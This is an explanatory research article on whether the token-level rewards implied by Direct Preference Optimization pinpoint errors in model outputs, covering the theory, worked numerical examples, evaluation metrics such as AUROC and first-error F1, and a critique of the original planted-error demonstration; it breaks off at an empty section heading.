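# Do the Token Rewards Implied by Direct Preference Optimization Locate Errors in Model Outputs?

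## What is the token reward of a DPO-trained model, and what should it do at an error?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between whole responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate scoring model on human judgements and then trains the language model to earn high scores from it. DPO skips the scoring model, but its mathematics lets the trained language model serve as one, and the score for a response splits into one number for each word or word fragment. Some researchers read a low number as a sign that the response goes wrong at that point. If they are right, the method would be useful, because judging a whole response takes less work than labelling each mistake in it.

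### From pairs of responses to a score for each token

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one from that distribution. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

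DPO begins with a fixed model, usually one that developers have already tuned on examples of good answers. This is the reference model. A copy of it becomes the model in training. The training data are preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a response $y^w$ that a judge preferred, and a response $y^l$ that the judge rejected. The judge can be a person, another model, or a program that checks the final answer. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

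$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big), \qquad r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference between the two logarithms is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, or the log ratio. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model near its starting point. The score $r$ is positive if training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if it has made the response less probable. The two models are identical at the start, so every score is zero. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

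The derivation of DPO justifies calling this log ratio a reward. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the chance that a judge prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues considered the language model that would get the most reward while staying close to the reference model. For that model, the log ratio times $\beta$ equals the reward of the response, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels in the difference. Minimizing the DPO loss therefore fits a reward model whose output is the log ratio times $\beta$.

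The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the score of a response is also a sum over its tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{t} \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y_t\mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid h_t)\big].$$

Each term of the sum is the implicit token reward of token $y_t$. Here $h_t$ is the prompt $x$ followed by $y_{<t}$, the tokens before $y_t$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives some token a probability of 0.10. If the trained model gives it 0.20, the token's reward is $0.1 \times \log 2$, or about +0.07, and if the trained model gives it 0.05, the reward is about −0.07. Both models must process the text, but neither needs to have written it. A researcher can therefore insert a mistake into a correct summary and see how the token rewards change, as the first test of the idea did.

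The sum is exact for any two language models, trained or not, so its exactness proves little. The loss depends only on totals, and a total can be right even when its individual terms are meaningless. Interpreting a term as a judgment of its token therefore requires a further argument.

### The reward of a token as a change in expectations

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, supplied that argument. They treated writing as a sequence of choices. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the choice $a_t$ is the next token. Each choice may earn some reward of its own, $r(s_t, a_t)$, and leads to a new state $s_{t+1}$. Every state also has a value, $V^*(s_t)$: roughly, how much reward to expect from there to the end of the response. For the optimal model $\pi^*$, the one that strikes the best balance between earning reward and staying near the reference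 model, they derived

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The left side is the implicit token reward, and the right side is the token's own reward plus the change it causes in expected future reward. A token scores high if it earns reward immediately or improves the response's prospects, and low if it damages those prospects. Similarly, a chess engine's evaluation falls at a blunder, then stays low and flat for the rest of the lost game.

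Often the judge gives one verdict, at the end, on the response as a whole. No token before the last then earns anything of its own, and the implicit token reward is purely the change in value. The value also takes a simple form in this case:

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big],$$

where $R$ is the final reward and the average runs over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the text from $s$. This average leans towards the good outcomes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, proved that a quantity of this form lies between the plain average outcome, which it approaches as $\beta$ grows large, and the best reachable outcome, which it approaches as $\beta$ shrinks to zero.

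The identity has two qualifications. The first is that the token reward is not unique. If we add to each token's reward the change in any function of the state from one state to the next, the preferences between responses and the optimal model stay the same. Many token-level rewards therefore fit the same judgements equally well, and the log ratio is only one of them. We cannot tell from it whether a judge disliked a particular word or whether that word only made a bad ending likely. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) accept this in *Se-DPO* and treat the log ratio as a convention, with the practical advantage that anyone with the same two models will compute the same numbers.

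The other qualification is that the result applies to an optimal model, whereas a real DPO model has seen a finite number of pairs and stopped training at some point. Zhao and colleagues followed token rewards through ordinary DPO training and found that the tokens with the largest rewards in absolute value changed as training went on. The top fifth early in training had limited overlap with the top fifth at the end. Two checkpoints from one training run can therefore give their largest rewards to different words.

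A weaker result holds without optimality. Yuan and colleagues proved that for any two language models, the sum of token rewards up to a given point equals the exponential average, over the reference model's possible continuations, of the *total log-ratio score* that the finished response would receive. So a token reward always measures a change in some kind of expected score. But the theorem doesn't establish that this score tracks correctness, and the two can diverge. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with DPO to write database queries and tracked the average implicit reward that it gave to its own output. When the training data contained queries without written reasoning, that reward kept rising after the accuracy of the queries had begun to fall. Token rewards from such a model would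 still measure changes in the expected score, but that score would be a poor estimate of correctness.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the reference model writes "Canberra" half the time and "Sydney" the other half. Each name is one token, and $\beta = 1$. A response that names Canberra gets a final reward of 1, and a response that names Sydney gets 0, whatever else the response contains.

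Before the name appears, the value is $\log(0.5e^1 + 0.5e^0) = \log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.62$. This is a little above the plain average of 0.5, because the exponential average gives more weight to the better outcome. If the next token is "Canberra", the final reward is certain to be 1, so the value rises to 1 and the token's reward is $1 - 0.62 = +0.38$. If the next token is "Sydney", the value falls to 0 and the token's reward is −0.62.

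The probabilities give the same numbers. The optimal model writes "Canberra" with probability 0.73 and "Sydney" with probability 0.27, which gives $\log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38$ for "Canberra" and $\log(0.27/0.5) = -0.62$ for "Sydney".

Every token after the name scores zero. After "Sydney" the value stays at 0. After "Canberra" it stays at 1 until the last token, where the reward of 1 replaces the expected reward of 1, for a net score of zero. Once the outcome is certain, the optimal model gives each token the same probability as the reference model does. If the wrong answer continues with "a harbour city in New South Wales", the log ratios of those words are therefore zero. The tokens before the name also score zero, provided that none of them changes the even odds.

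The size of the drop depends on how likely the mistake was and on $\beta$:

| Reference model's chance of the correct token | β | Value before the choice | Reward of the correct token | Reward of the wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | +0.38 | −0.62 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 | +0.07 | −0.93 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.16 | +0.84 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.93 | +0.07 | −0.93 |

The drop in reward is shallower at a mistake the reference model usually makes than at one it rarely makes, even if both answers are equally wrong, because the expected reward was already low. This makes a model's habitual mistakes harder to find, and they are often the ones most worth finding. A small $\beta$ deepens the drop, and researchers tend to use small values. Yuan and colleagues chose 0.05, and Liu and colleagues chose 0.1. In the table's last row, the wrong token stands out more than ten times as strongly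 as the right one.

Zero is also a poor dividing line between good and bad tokens. In the first row, the reference model gives the two tokens equal probability, and their scores average −0.12. Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper shows that, in general, the average token reward on text produced by the reference model is negative whenever the DPO-trained model differs from it. An error should therefore score lower than the tokens around it, and a mildly negative score by itself is little evidence of a mistake.

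### Where the drop should fall

Based on this example, the implicit token reward should drop at the token that commits the response to the error, then immediately return to its usual level, even while the text is still wrong. A score that stayed low across the whole mistaken passage would be measuring something else, perhaps how much the passage resembles rejected responses in general.

People who label mathematical reasoning similarly often mark only the first wrong step of a solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) adopts this rule because it may become unclear what "correct" means for the steps that follow. For example, a later step can be a valid deduction from a false premise. Under the identity, such a step changes no expectations, so its reward should be near zero.

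The token that commits the answer to an error may not be the one a reader would underline. For example, if the answer were "The capital is the harbour city of Sydney", the reference model would almost certainly go on to name Sydney once it had written "harbour". The token reward should therefore dip at "harbour" and be close to zero at "Sydney", even though an annotator would mark "Sydney" as the error.

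When a model can still correct an error, the penalty for it may be split between two places. If the reference model recovers from the wrong token one time in five, for example by correcting itself a sentence later, and the other numbers of the first example stay the same, the wrong token lowers the value from 0.71 to 0.30, a reward of −0.41. Another −0.30 comes at the point where the last chance to correct the error passes. If the response does correct it, the correction gets a reward of +0.70 instead. Long solutions, in which a model checks its own work, should therefore show a smaller dip at the error and, if it is never corrected, a second dip later.

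The token reward would also drop several times if the judge penalized each false statement separately. Each penalty would enter through $r(s_t, a_t)$, so two independent mistakes in one summary should produce two drops.

### Ranking responses and locating errors

A reward model is any model that turns a response into a score, and tests of DPO's token rewards use several kinds. An explicit reward model is a language model with one extra output layer that maps the network's internal representation of the text to a single number. Developers typically train it on preference pairs, with the same form of loss that DPO uses. A DPO reward model (DPO-RM) is a DPO-trained language model used to score text by the log ratio rather than to write it.

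The implicit process reward model (implicit PRM) uses the same log ratio but learns from whole solutions labelled correct or incorrect, so it doesn't need pairs. Process reward models score each step of a solution and ordinarily need a label for each step. Yuan and colleagues estimated that a common automatic way of producing those labels, which samples many continuations from every step, takes about 39 times as much computation as their approach. They also used "implicit PRM" for DPO-trained versions, but Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, reserve the name for models trained on correct/incorrect labels.

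Researchers test these models on two tasks, ranking and localizing. Ranking means giving the better of two whole responses the higher total reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Localizing means identifying the token, passage or step where a single response goes wrong. It depends on how the total is divided among the tokens, which does not affect ranking.

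A model can rank two responses correctly without its token rewards locating the error. The response that names Sydney has a total of −0.62. If the whole penalty moved from the name to the closing full stop, the total and the training loss on the pair would stay the same, and the response would still lose to its rival, but the lowest token reward would be on a punctuation mark. Conversely, a dip of −0.62 in exactly the right place may be lost in the total if three hundred other tokens each add a little noise.

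Much of the published evidence on DPO's implicit rewards is about ranking answers. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared how well DPO-RMs and explicit reward models tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The two were about even on data like the training data, but the DPO-RM did modestly worse on data from other sources, by 3% on average and 7% at worst. These results don't show where in an answer the DPO-RM assigns low reward.

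Some ranking tests look like localization tests because they use scores for parts of a response. Yuan and colleagues sampled several solutions to each math problem, scored every step, gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, and kept the solution with the highest score. The DPO version of their model reached an average accuracy of 50.4%, against 47.8% for a model trained on automatically generated step labels. This is a good result for choosing solutions, but the model could achieve it even if the lowest-scoring step in a bad solution were regularly not the faulty one, as long as bad solutions had lower minimum scores than good ones.

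The same caution applies to gains in training. Reinforcement learning usually attaches the whole learned reward to the last token of a response. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) instead gave each token its implicit DPO reward and trained on those rewards. Their model beat one trained by the standard procedure by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction following. Spreading the reward across tokens evidently helps a model learn, but this doesn't show that the reward falls on the right tokens.

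Gao and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same models. With a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B, their DPO-RM nearly matched an explicit reward model at choosing among sampled solutions, with 26.3% accuracy against 27.1%. At finding the first wrong step in a solution, on a benchmark called ProcessBench, it scored 27.8 against the explicit model's 38.2. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the gap on ProcessBench shrank to about three points. Gao and colleagues attribute the weaker error-finding to the training signal, which fixes the total reward for a response but only loosely determines how that total is divided among the tokens. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the format of the solutions changed along with the task, and only the sampled solutions had the same format as the training data.

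## How is a token reward scored against error labels?

To check whether low token rewards fall on errors, researchers need texts with the errors already marked and a rule for comparing the marks with the rewards. Both vary from study to study, and the same rewards can score well under one rule and poorly under another.

### From marked text to labelled tokens

An error span is a continuous stretch of text that an annotator has marked as wrong, such as an arithmetic mistake or a mistranslated noun. The annotator can be a person or a model. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used two large language models, GPT-5 and o3, to mark the wrong fragments of math solutions. Human raters then gave the annotations on math and science problems an average score of 4.63 out of 5.

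Annotators use a narrower test for hallucination spans. They mark words that the source material contradicts or fails to support, so a true statement in a summary can count as a hallucination if the article never made it. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) merges six human-annotated collections of such spans, 6,461 examples in all, from summaries, translations, biographies and answers to questions. Huang and Lane report noisy labels and ambiguous span boundaries. In one collection, annotators had graded doubtful passages as questionable, benign or unwanted, and Huang and Lane had to convert those grades to yes-or-no labels.

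Labels on math solutions are coarser: the number of the first wrong step says nothing about which words in it are wrong.

Marked error spans rarely line up with tokens, so scoring needs a rule for labeling each token. Huang and Lane, and Min and colleagues, both count a token as wrong if any part of it overlaps a marked span. If a model writes "1250" as the tokens "12" and "50", and the annotator marks only the final zero, "50" counts as wrong and "12" as correct.

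### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Some measures need a yes-or-no verdict on every token. The researcher picks a threshold and flags each token whose reward falls below it. If $F$ is the set of flagged tokens and $W$ the set of tokens labelled wrong, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap W|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap W|}{|W|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

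Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of errors that are flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so a scorer with very low precision gets a low F1 even if its recall is perfect.

AUROC needs no threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one wrong token and one correct token in which the wrong token has the lower reward, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

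Suppose a response has eight tokens and an annotator has marked the third and fourth as wrong:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | +0.1 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.9 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Label | correct | correct | wrong | wrong | correct | correct | correct | correct |

Multiplying by β would not change the order or signs of these log ratios, so we can use them directly. The two wrong tokens and six correct ones make twelve pairs of one wrong and one correct token. Token 3 has a lower log ratio than all six correct tokens, and token 4 has a lower one than all of them except token 6. The wrong token is lower in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92.

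The verdicts that depend on a threshold are less flattering:

| Tokens flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest (3) | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| The two lowest (3, 6) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| The three lowest (3, 4, 6) | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| All below zero (2, 3, 4, 6, 8) | 2/5 | 1 | 0.57 |
| All eight | 1/4 | 1 | 0.40 |

How good the scorer looks on these eight tokens depends on the metric. The AUROC alone makes it look nearly perfect. The response has two wrong tokens, and flagging the two tokens with the lowest rewards catches only one of them. Flagging every token with a reward below zero catches both, but three of the five flagged tokens are correct.

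The last row of the table gives a baseline that flags every token, which has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of wrong tokens. In Huang and Lane's collection, that share runs from 3% of words in one set of summaries to 47% in another, so flagging every word would get an F1 of about 0.06 on the first set and 0.64 on the second. An F1 of 0.5 would be far above the baseline on the first set and below it on the second.

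AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so it can make a scorer look better than it is when errors are rare. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), a study of detecting hallucinations from a model's internal states, only 57 of the 11,914 tokens in one test set were the first token of a hallucinated span. Even with an AUROC of 0.95, an average of nearly 600 other tokens would be ranked as more suspicious than each of those 57. For this reason Min and colleagues also report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when false alarms far outnumber real errors.

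### Choices behind the numbers

An AUROC can compare tokens within one response or across many. Min and colleagues pool the tokens of all flawed responses. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) calculates it both ways. Pooling can give a high AUROC to a scorer that locates no errors. For example, one ten-token response might have no errors and a reward of 0 on every token, while another has five wrong tokens and a reward of −1 on every token. The pooled AUROC is 0.83 because the rewards separate the two responses, but the AUROC within the flawed response is 0.5, which is chance. Min and colleagues reduce this effect by pooling only flawed responses, though some of these may still have lower rewards throughout than others.

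A DPO reward is supposed to be lower at errors, so an AUROC of 0.3 counts against it and shouldn't be inverted to 0.7. Snel and Oh, who tested signals such as the model's uncertainty about the next token, inverted the scores of any signal whose average AUROC was below 0.5. That makes sense for a signal with no predicted direction.

A DPO reward that behaved just as the theory predicts would look close to guesswork under the overlap rule, because the rule labels every token in an error span while the theory predicts a dip only where the text commits to the error. Snel and Oh found a median span of six to eight tokens in RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported passages in model answers. With the best of their uncertainty signals, the AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a span and barely above 0.5 for the later ones. They didn't test DPO rewards, but suppose one dips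 at the first token of a seven-token span and is indistinguishable from ordinary text at the other six. The first token's reward is then lower than that of every ordinary token, and the other six are lower half the time, so the AUROC is 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/2, or 0.57. Flagging only the first token gives a precision of 1, a recall of 1/7 and an F1 of 0.25.

Other researchers score whole spans. In *ToolHACE* (2026), a predicted span counts as right only if its overlap with a marked span, divided by the total length the two cover, exceeds 0.75. *HalluPeer* (2026) has an exact score, which requires both ends to match, and a lenient one, which requires only one shared token. The example's five below-zero tokens form three spans: tokens 2–4, token 6 and token 8. Only the first touches the marked span, tokens 3–4, and they share two of the three tokens they cover, or 0.67. The lenient F1 is therefore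 0.50, while the exact F1 and the one with the 0.75 requirement are both zero. *SOPO* (2026) scores characters, so one long wrong word can count more than several short ones.

Token F1 can't score a response without errors, because it has no error tokens to recall. Min and colleagues score such responses separately, by the share of tokens that a detector leaves unflagged. Keeping the two scores separate exposes detectors that hardly flag anything. On a set of competition problems, the small model Qwen3-0.6B, before any training as a detector, left 98.9% of the tokens in error-free solutions unflagged but had an F1 of only 9.9 out of 100 on the flawed ones.

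### How ProcessBench labels the first wrong step

Gao and colleagues compared DPO-RMs with other reward models on *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Its problems come from GSM8K, a test set of grade-school problems, and from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which contain competition- or olympiad-level problems. Twelve openly available models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions.

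The models broke their solutions into paragraphs inconsistently, some splitting them into many fragments and others into a few long blocks. Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones so that each paragraph held one complete piece of reasoning. They discarded any solution whose final answer changed, then sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

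The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an examination first. They looked for the earliest error in each solution, which could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misapplied concept or a missing justification. They could see a reference solution, because they hesitated over the harder problems without one. Three people judged each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same answer, and discarded the solution if three never agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions. Of the 3,400 that remain, 2,221 have a labelled first error and 1,179 have none.

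The labeling was careful, but the first three annotators all agreed on only 67% of the flawed solutions kept from GSM8K and 48% of those kept from Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some error locations may be wrong, especially for the olympiad problems, and that the discarded solutions may have been the hardest.

The ProcessBench labels also differ from what many reward models learn, because a solution can contain an error and still reach the right answer. Annotators found an error in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer, and in 52% of those for Omni-MATH. If a mistake doesn't change the chance of a right answer, a reward trained on final answers should be zero there, but on ProcessBench it is still supposed to flag the mistake.

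### From token rewards to a step score

ProcessBench asks for a step, and a DPO-RM produces a number for each token, so the token rewards have to become a step score. Write $\ell_t$ for the implicit token reward of token $t$, and let a step run from token $a$ to token $b$. Gao and colleagues describe two versions:

$$\text{step only: } \sigma\Big(\sum_{t=a}^{b} \ell_t\Big), \qquad \text{whole prefix: } \sigma\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{b} \ell_t\Big).$$

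The step-only sum covers the step's own tokens, while the whole-prefix sum covers everything from the start of the solution to the end of the step. The whole-prefix sum is the change in expected reward since the prompt, and the step-only sum is the change across one step, using the value from the previous section. Subtracting the previous step's whole-prefix sum from the current step's gives the current step's step-only sum, which is how Yuan and colleagues define the reward of a step.

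The step-only and whole-prefix scores can disagree about where a solution went wrong. Suppose four steps have step-only sums of +0.8, +0.3, −0.6 and +0.1, and the threshold is zero. The step-only score flags step 3. The whole-prefix sums are +0.8, +1.1, +0.5 and +0.6, so that score flags nothing, because the positive rewards from the first two steps outweigh the drop. With a threshold of −0.5, the whole-prefix score can instead flag an error that the step-only score misses. If the first two steps each sum to −0.3, the whole-prefix sum falls to −0.6, although neither step would be flagged alone. Long solutions are prone to this gradual decline because the average token reward is slightly negative. Gao and colleagues preferred the step-only score, which also gave their models higher results.

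With a small β, the scores from $\sigma$ cluster near 0.5. At β = 0.05, a step that the trained model finds 55 times less likely than the reference model does has token rewards that sum to about −0.2 and a score of 0.45. Nearly all steps may score within a few hundredths of 0.5, so a small shift in the threshold can change the classification of many of them.

Min and colleagues made the opposite conversion, giving every token the score of its step so that they could compare ordinary process reward models with their own token-level detector. Step-level models can then be tested at the token level, but their scores cannot show which part of a bad step is wrong.

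### First-error F1 and its threshold

The scorer marks the first step whose score falls below a given threshold as the error, or predicts no error if no step does. For a flawed solution, the prediction is right only if it is exactly the labelled step, and for a correct solution, only if it is "no error". First-error F1 is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on these two groups, whereas token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

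If a scorer gets 30% of flawed solutions and 70% of correct ones right, its first-error F1 is 2 × 30 × 70 / (30 + 70) = 42. A scorer that never reports an error gets 0% and 100%, for an F1 of 0, although a plain average would give both scorers 50. A scorer that always names step 1 also gets 0, since it fails on every correct solution. Real models can also score low because of this kind of imbalance. When Zheng and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to look for errors on GSM8K, it named the right step in 44.4% of flawed solutions but found no error in only 6.2% of the correct ones, for an F1 of 10.9.

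Unlike AUROC, the measure has no fixed score for random guessing. If each solution has seven steps, any first error is in step 3, and a scorer flags each step independently with probability 1/6, it correctly identifies the first error in 12% of the incorrect solutions and flags nothing in 28% of the correct ones. This gives an F1 of about 16, so scores in the twenties are only slightly better than chance on such solutions.

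The measure counts only the first step that scores below the threshold, even if a later step scores lower. With a threshold of 0.5, step scores of 0.49, 0.55 and 0.30 make step 1 the predicted error. If the annotators marked step 3, the prediction is wrong, even though step 3 has the lowest score.

For models that output a continuous score, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on GSM8K and kept it for the other three sets. The GSM8K threshold was therefore tuned on the same labels used to score it, and the other results depend on how well a threshold fitted to grade-school problems suits harder ones. To measure the effect, they also chose the best threshold for each set separately for two of Skywork's process reward models. The larger model's F1 on OlympiadBench rose from 22.9 to 27.1, mostly because it found no error in 48% of the correct solutions, up from 32%.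 On MATH the gain was under a point. Zheng and colleagues treat these tuned figures as upper bounds, since choosing the thresholds requires the labels.

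## What did the first test, with errors planted in summaries, show?

The idea that DPO's token rewards locate mistakes goes back to one figure and a short appendix in *From r to Q*. After deriving the token reward mathematically, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a trained model's rewards would single out the words a reader would object to. They planted mistakes in copies of correct summaries of Reddit posts, then coloured each token of both versions by its implicit reward.

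### The three altered summaries

The model was Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues tuned it to write summaries, then trained a copy of this reference model with DPO for one pass through the Reddit TL;DR dataset, with β set to 0.1. OpenAI collected the dataset's 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of forum posts. People compared whole summaries, so the training data didn't include which words made one summary worse than another.

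The example in the main text comes from a personal finance forum. The poster had named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 in an interview, received an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level job, and wondered whether to negotiate. The altered summary raises the salary to "250k" and calls the job a "management position". Rafailov and colleagues report that both errors stand out in the colouring, while the other tokens have roughly the same values as in the correct version.

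The appendix adds two more posts. In one, a former high-school runner has taken up the sport again after four years and developed shin splints, and the altered summary mentions a "busted knee". In the other, someone asks whether a school should replace its Sony video camera with a cheap Canon, and the altered summary mentions an "iPhone". Rafailov and colleagues write that for all three posts DPO identifies the wrong tokens and "correctly classifies this pair", which presumably means that the correct summary gets the higher total reward.

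This design suits the question because the two versions differ only in the edit, so a difference in colour can't come from the topic or general style of the summary. The location of the error is also known, whereas ProcessBench annotators often disagreed about where errors were.

In the salary example, which has two errors, the model picked out the first, "250k", gave reasonable values to the words after it, and then picked out the second, "management position". Rafailov and colleagues call this a promising sign of "stitching", a term from reinforcement learning on recorded data for combining parts of different recorded attempts into a sequence that none of the recordings contains. Here, stitching would mean that a model trained on judgments of whole summaries had learned something about their parts and could apply it to a combination of good and bad parts that it had never seen.

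The paper's abstract claims only "some type of credit assignment", meaning some ability to divide the blame for a bad response among its tokens. The paper describes the experiment as a qualitative evaluation and says twice that the idea needs study on a larger scale.

### What three examples can support

A method that usually fails could still succeed on all three examples. If the rewards identified a planted error only 37% of the time, three randomly chosen examples would all succeed about one time in twenty. The posts may also not have been chosen at random. Rafailov and colleagues call them a "generic set" and the salary example "representative", but they don't say how they chose them or how many other summaries they coloured. They also give no rule for deciding when a token counts as identified, so readers have to judge success by eye.

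Part of the reported pattern would have appeared whatever the model had learned. A token's log ratio depends only on the token and the text before it, so every token before the first planted error has exactly the same reward in both versions of the summary. Stability can be tested only on the words after the error. The theory predicts stable rewards there, since a word that changes no expectations should score as usual. But we would also expect them if DPO had barely changed the model's probabilities for ordinary words, and that could be true of a model that cannot locate errors.

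The planted errors are also easy ones, because each contains a word that isn't in its post. The camera post never mentions an iPhone, the runner never mentions a knee, and nobody in the salary post earns 250k or manages anything. A program that flagged every content word missing from the post would have caught all four errors, along with any harmless paraphrases. The rewards may well do better than such a program, but Rafailov and colleagues didn't compare them with any other method. They also didn't colour the same summaries by each word's improbability under the reference model, so the rewards may have picked out the errors simply because those words were improbable.

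Errors that models make on their own can look quite different from planted ones. Another appendix of the same paper, which illustrates a different experiment, prints summaries written by the DPO-trained models, and some contain such errors. In one post, a security guard notices a man in a wheelchair stuck at a kerb, pushes him to a hospital, and reflects that this would never have happened with headphones in. One of the model's summaries says the guard helped the man "because I had headphones in", which reverses the point of the post using the post's own words. Another summary says that a graduate student living on loans has inherited money.

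Nobody coloured these summaries, but the theory gives a reason to expect weaker results on them, because the reward drops less at mistakes the reference model often makes. A trained summarizer would hardly ever write "iPhone" in a summary of the camera post, so if the model has learned to value accuracy, the drop at that word should be close to the largest possible. The DPO-trained model produced the headphones error, so it must have given that error a reasonable probability. If the reference model gave it a similar probability, the log ratio there would be close to zero.

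The evidence for stitching is even weaker, because the two errors in the salary example are related. Rafailov and colleagues chose a higher-level job and a matching salary, so "250k" may make "management position" more probable under the model. To test whether the model scored the second error separately, they would have needed to compare the reward for "management position" in this summary with its reward in a summary that gave the real salary and the false job title. Stitching also usually refers to what a system does, and here the model only scored text that people had written for it. Scoring the parts sensibly may be necessary for stitching, but it isn't an instance of it.

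If the second highlight is real, it suggests that each false statement lowers the reward separately, and that the first doesn't completely ruin the summary.

### Should a wrong token be dark or light?

The figure's caption is a problem for anyone repeating the test. It includes the colour key "darker is higher" and the claim that the model "correctly highlights the erroneous statements". If the highlighted tokens are the dark ones, the planted errors received more reward than the words around them. DPO training would then have made "250k" more probable than it was under the reference model, the opposite of what the theory requires.

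The appendix states that the model classified the pairs correctly, which helps to settle whether "250k" received a low or a high reward. Suppose that the rewards for the words common to both salary summaries add up to −1.00 in each version, and that the true salary contributes −0.05. If "250k" scores −0.60, the totals are −1.05 for the correct summary and −1.60 for the altered one, so the model ranks the correct summary higher. If "250k" scores +0.20, the altered summary's total is −0.80 and the model ranks it higher, which contradicts the appendix.

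The literal reading holds only under awkward assumptions. One is that the words shared by both summaries lost a good deal of reward after the error, but Rafailov and colleagues say that those words hardly changed. Another is that the true salary scored even higher than the false one, in which case the colouring would be darker on the correct salary than on the error.

Most likely, the wrong tokens had low rewards and the caption describes the scale backwards. The shading may instead have shown the size of the reward regardless of its sign, or the errors may have stood out by being pale. The formula in the passage describing the experiment is also reversed, giving the probability of the state given the token instead of the probability of the token given the state. *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* (2024) is clearer about its colours in a later test on charts and diagrams.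 It shows negative rewards in blue and positive ones in orange, and reports negative rewards at several mistakes.

Even so, the classification result shows only that the planted words scored lower in total than the words they replaced, assuming the shared words kept their values. The planted words did not necessarily score lower than their neighbours. The claim that the errors stand out from the rest of the text depends on the colours alone, and the caption gives neither a numerical scale nor any indication of whether the two summaries share one. If they don't, the same shade could represent different rewards on the left and right.

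The direction of the scale matters once someone replaces the colours with a score, because reading it backwards would turn an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1.

A high log ratio can also be used deliberately as a warning sign. *TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) modifies DPO training to penalize tokens with high log ratios in rejected responses. Ji and Wan argue that when the trained model has become more confident than the reference model about part of a bad response, that confidence is misplaced. Their method turns the log ratio into a non-negative risk score, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. It then sets a threshold from the median score in the response and the typical distance from that median, and penalizes tokens at or above it.

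The two readings can be consistent because they have different targets. Rafailov and colleagues use the trained model to judge a text, while Ji and Wan already know that the text is bad and look for places where the model has failed to learn this. But the two methods select opposite tokens. In the eight-token example from the previous section, the two wrong tokens had log ratios of −1.5 and −0.3, so Ji and Wan's version with zeros would give both a risk of zero. The whole penalty would fall on the first and seventh tokens, which are correct but have the only positive log ratios.

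Ji and Wan report that their method beats standard DPO by more than 10% on two instruction-following benchmarks. This shows that the penalty is useful in training, but not that the penalized tokens are errors, since none of their measures compares those tokens with marked mistakes. The penalty might help simply by discouraging large departures from the reference model.

### How later papers cited the demonstration

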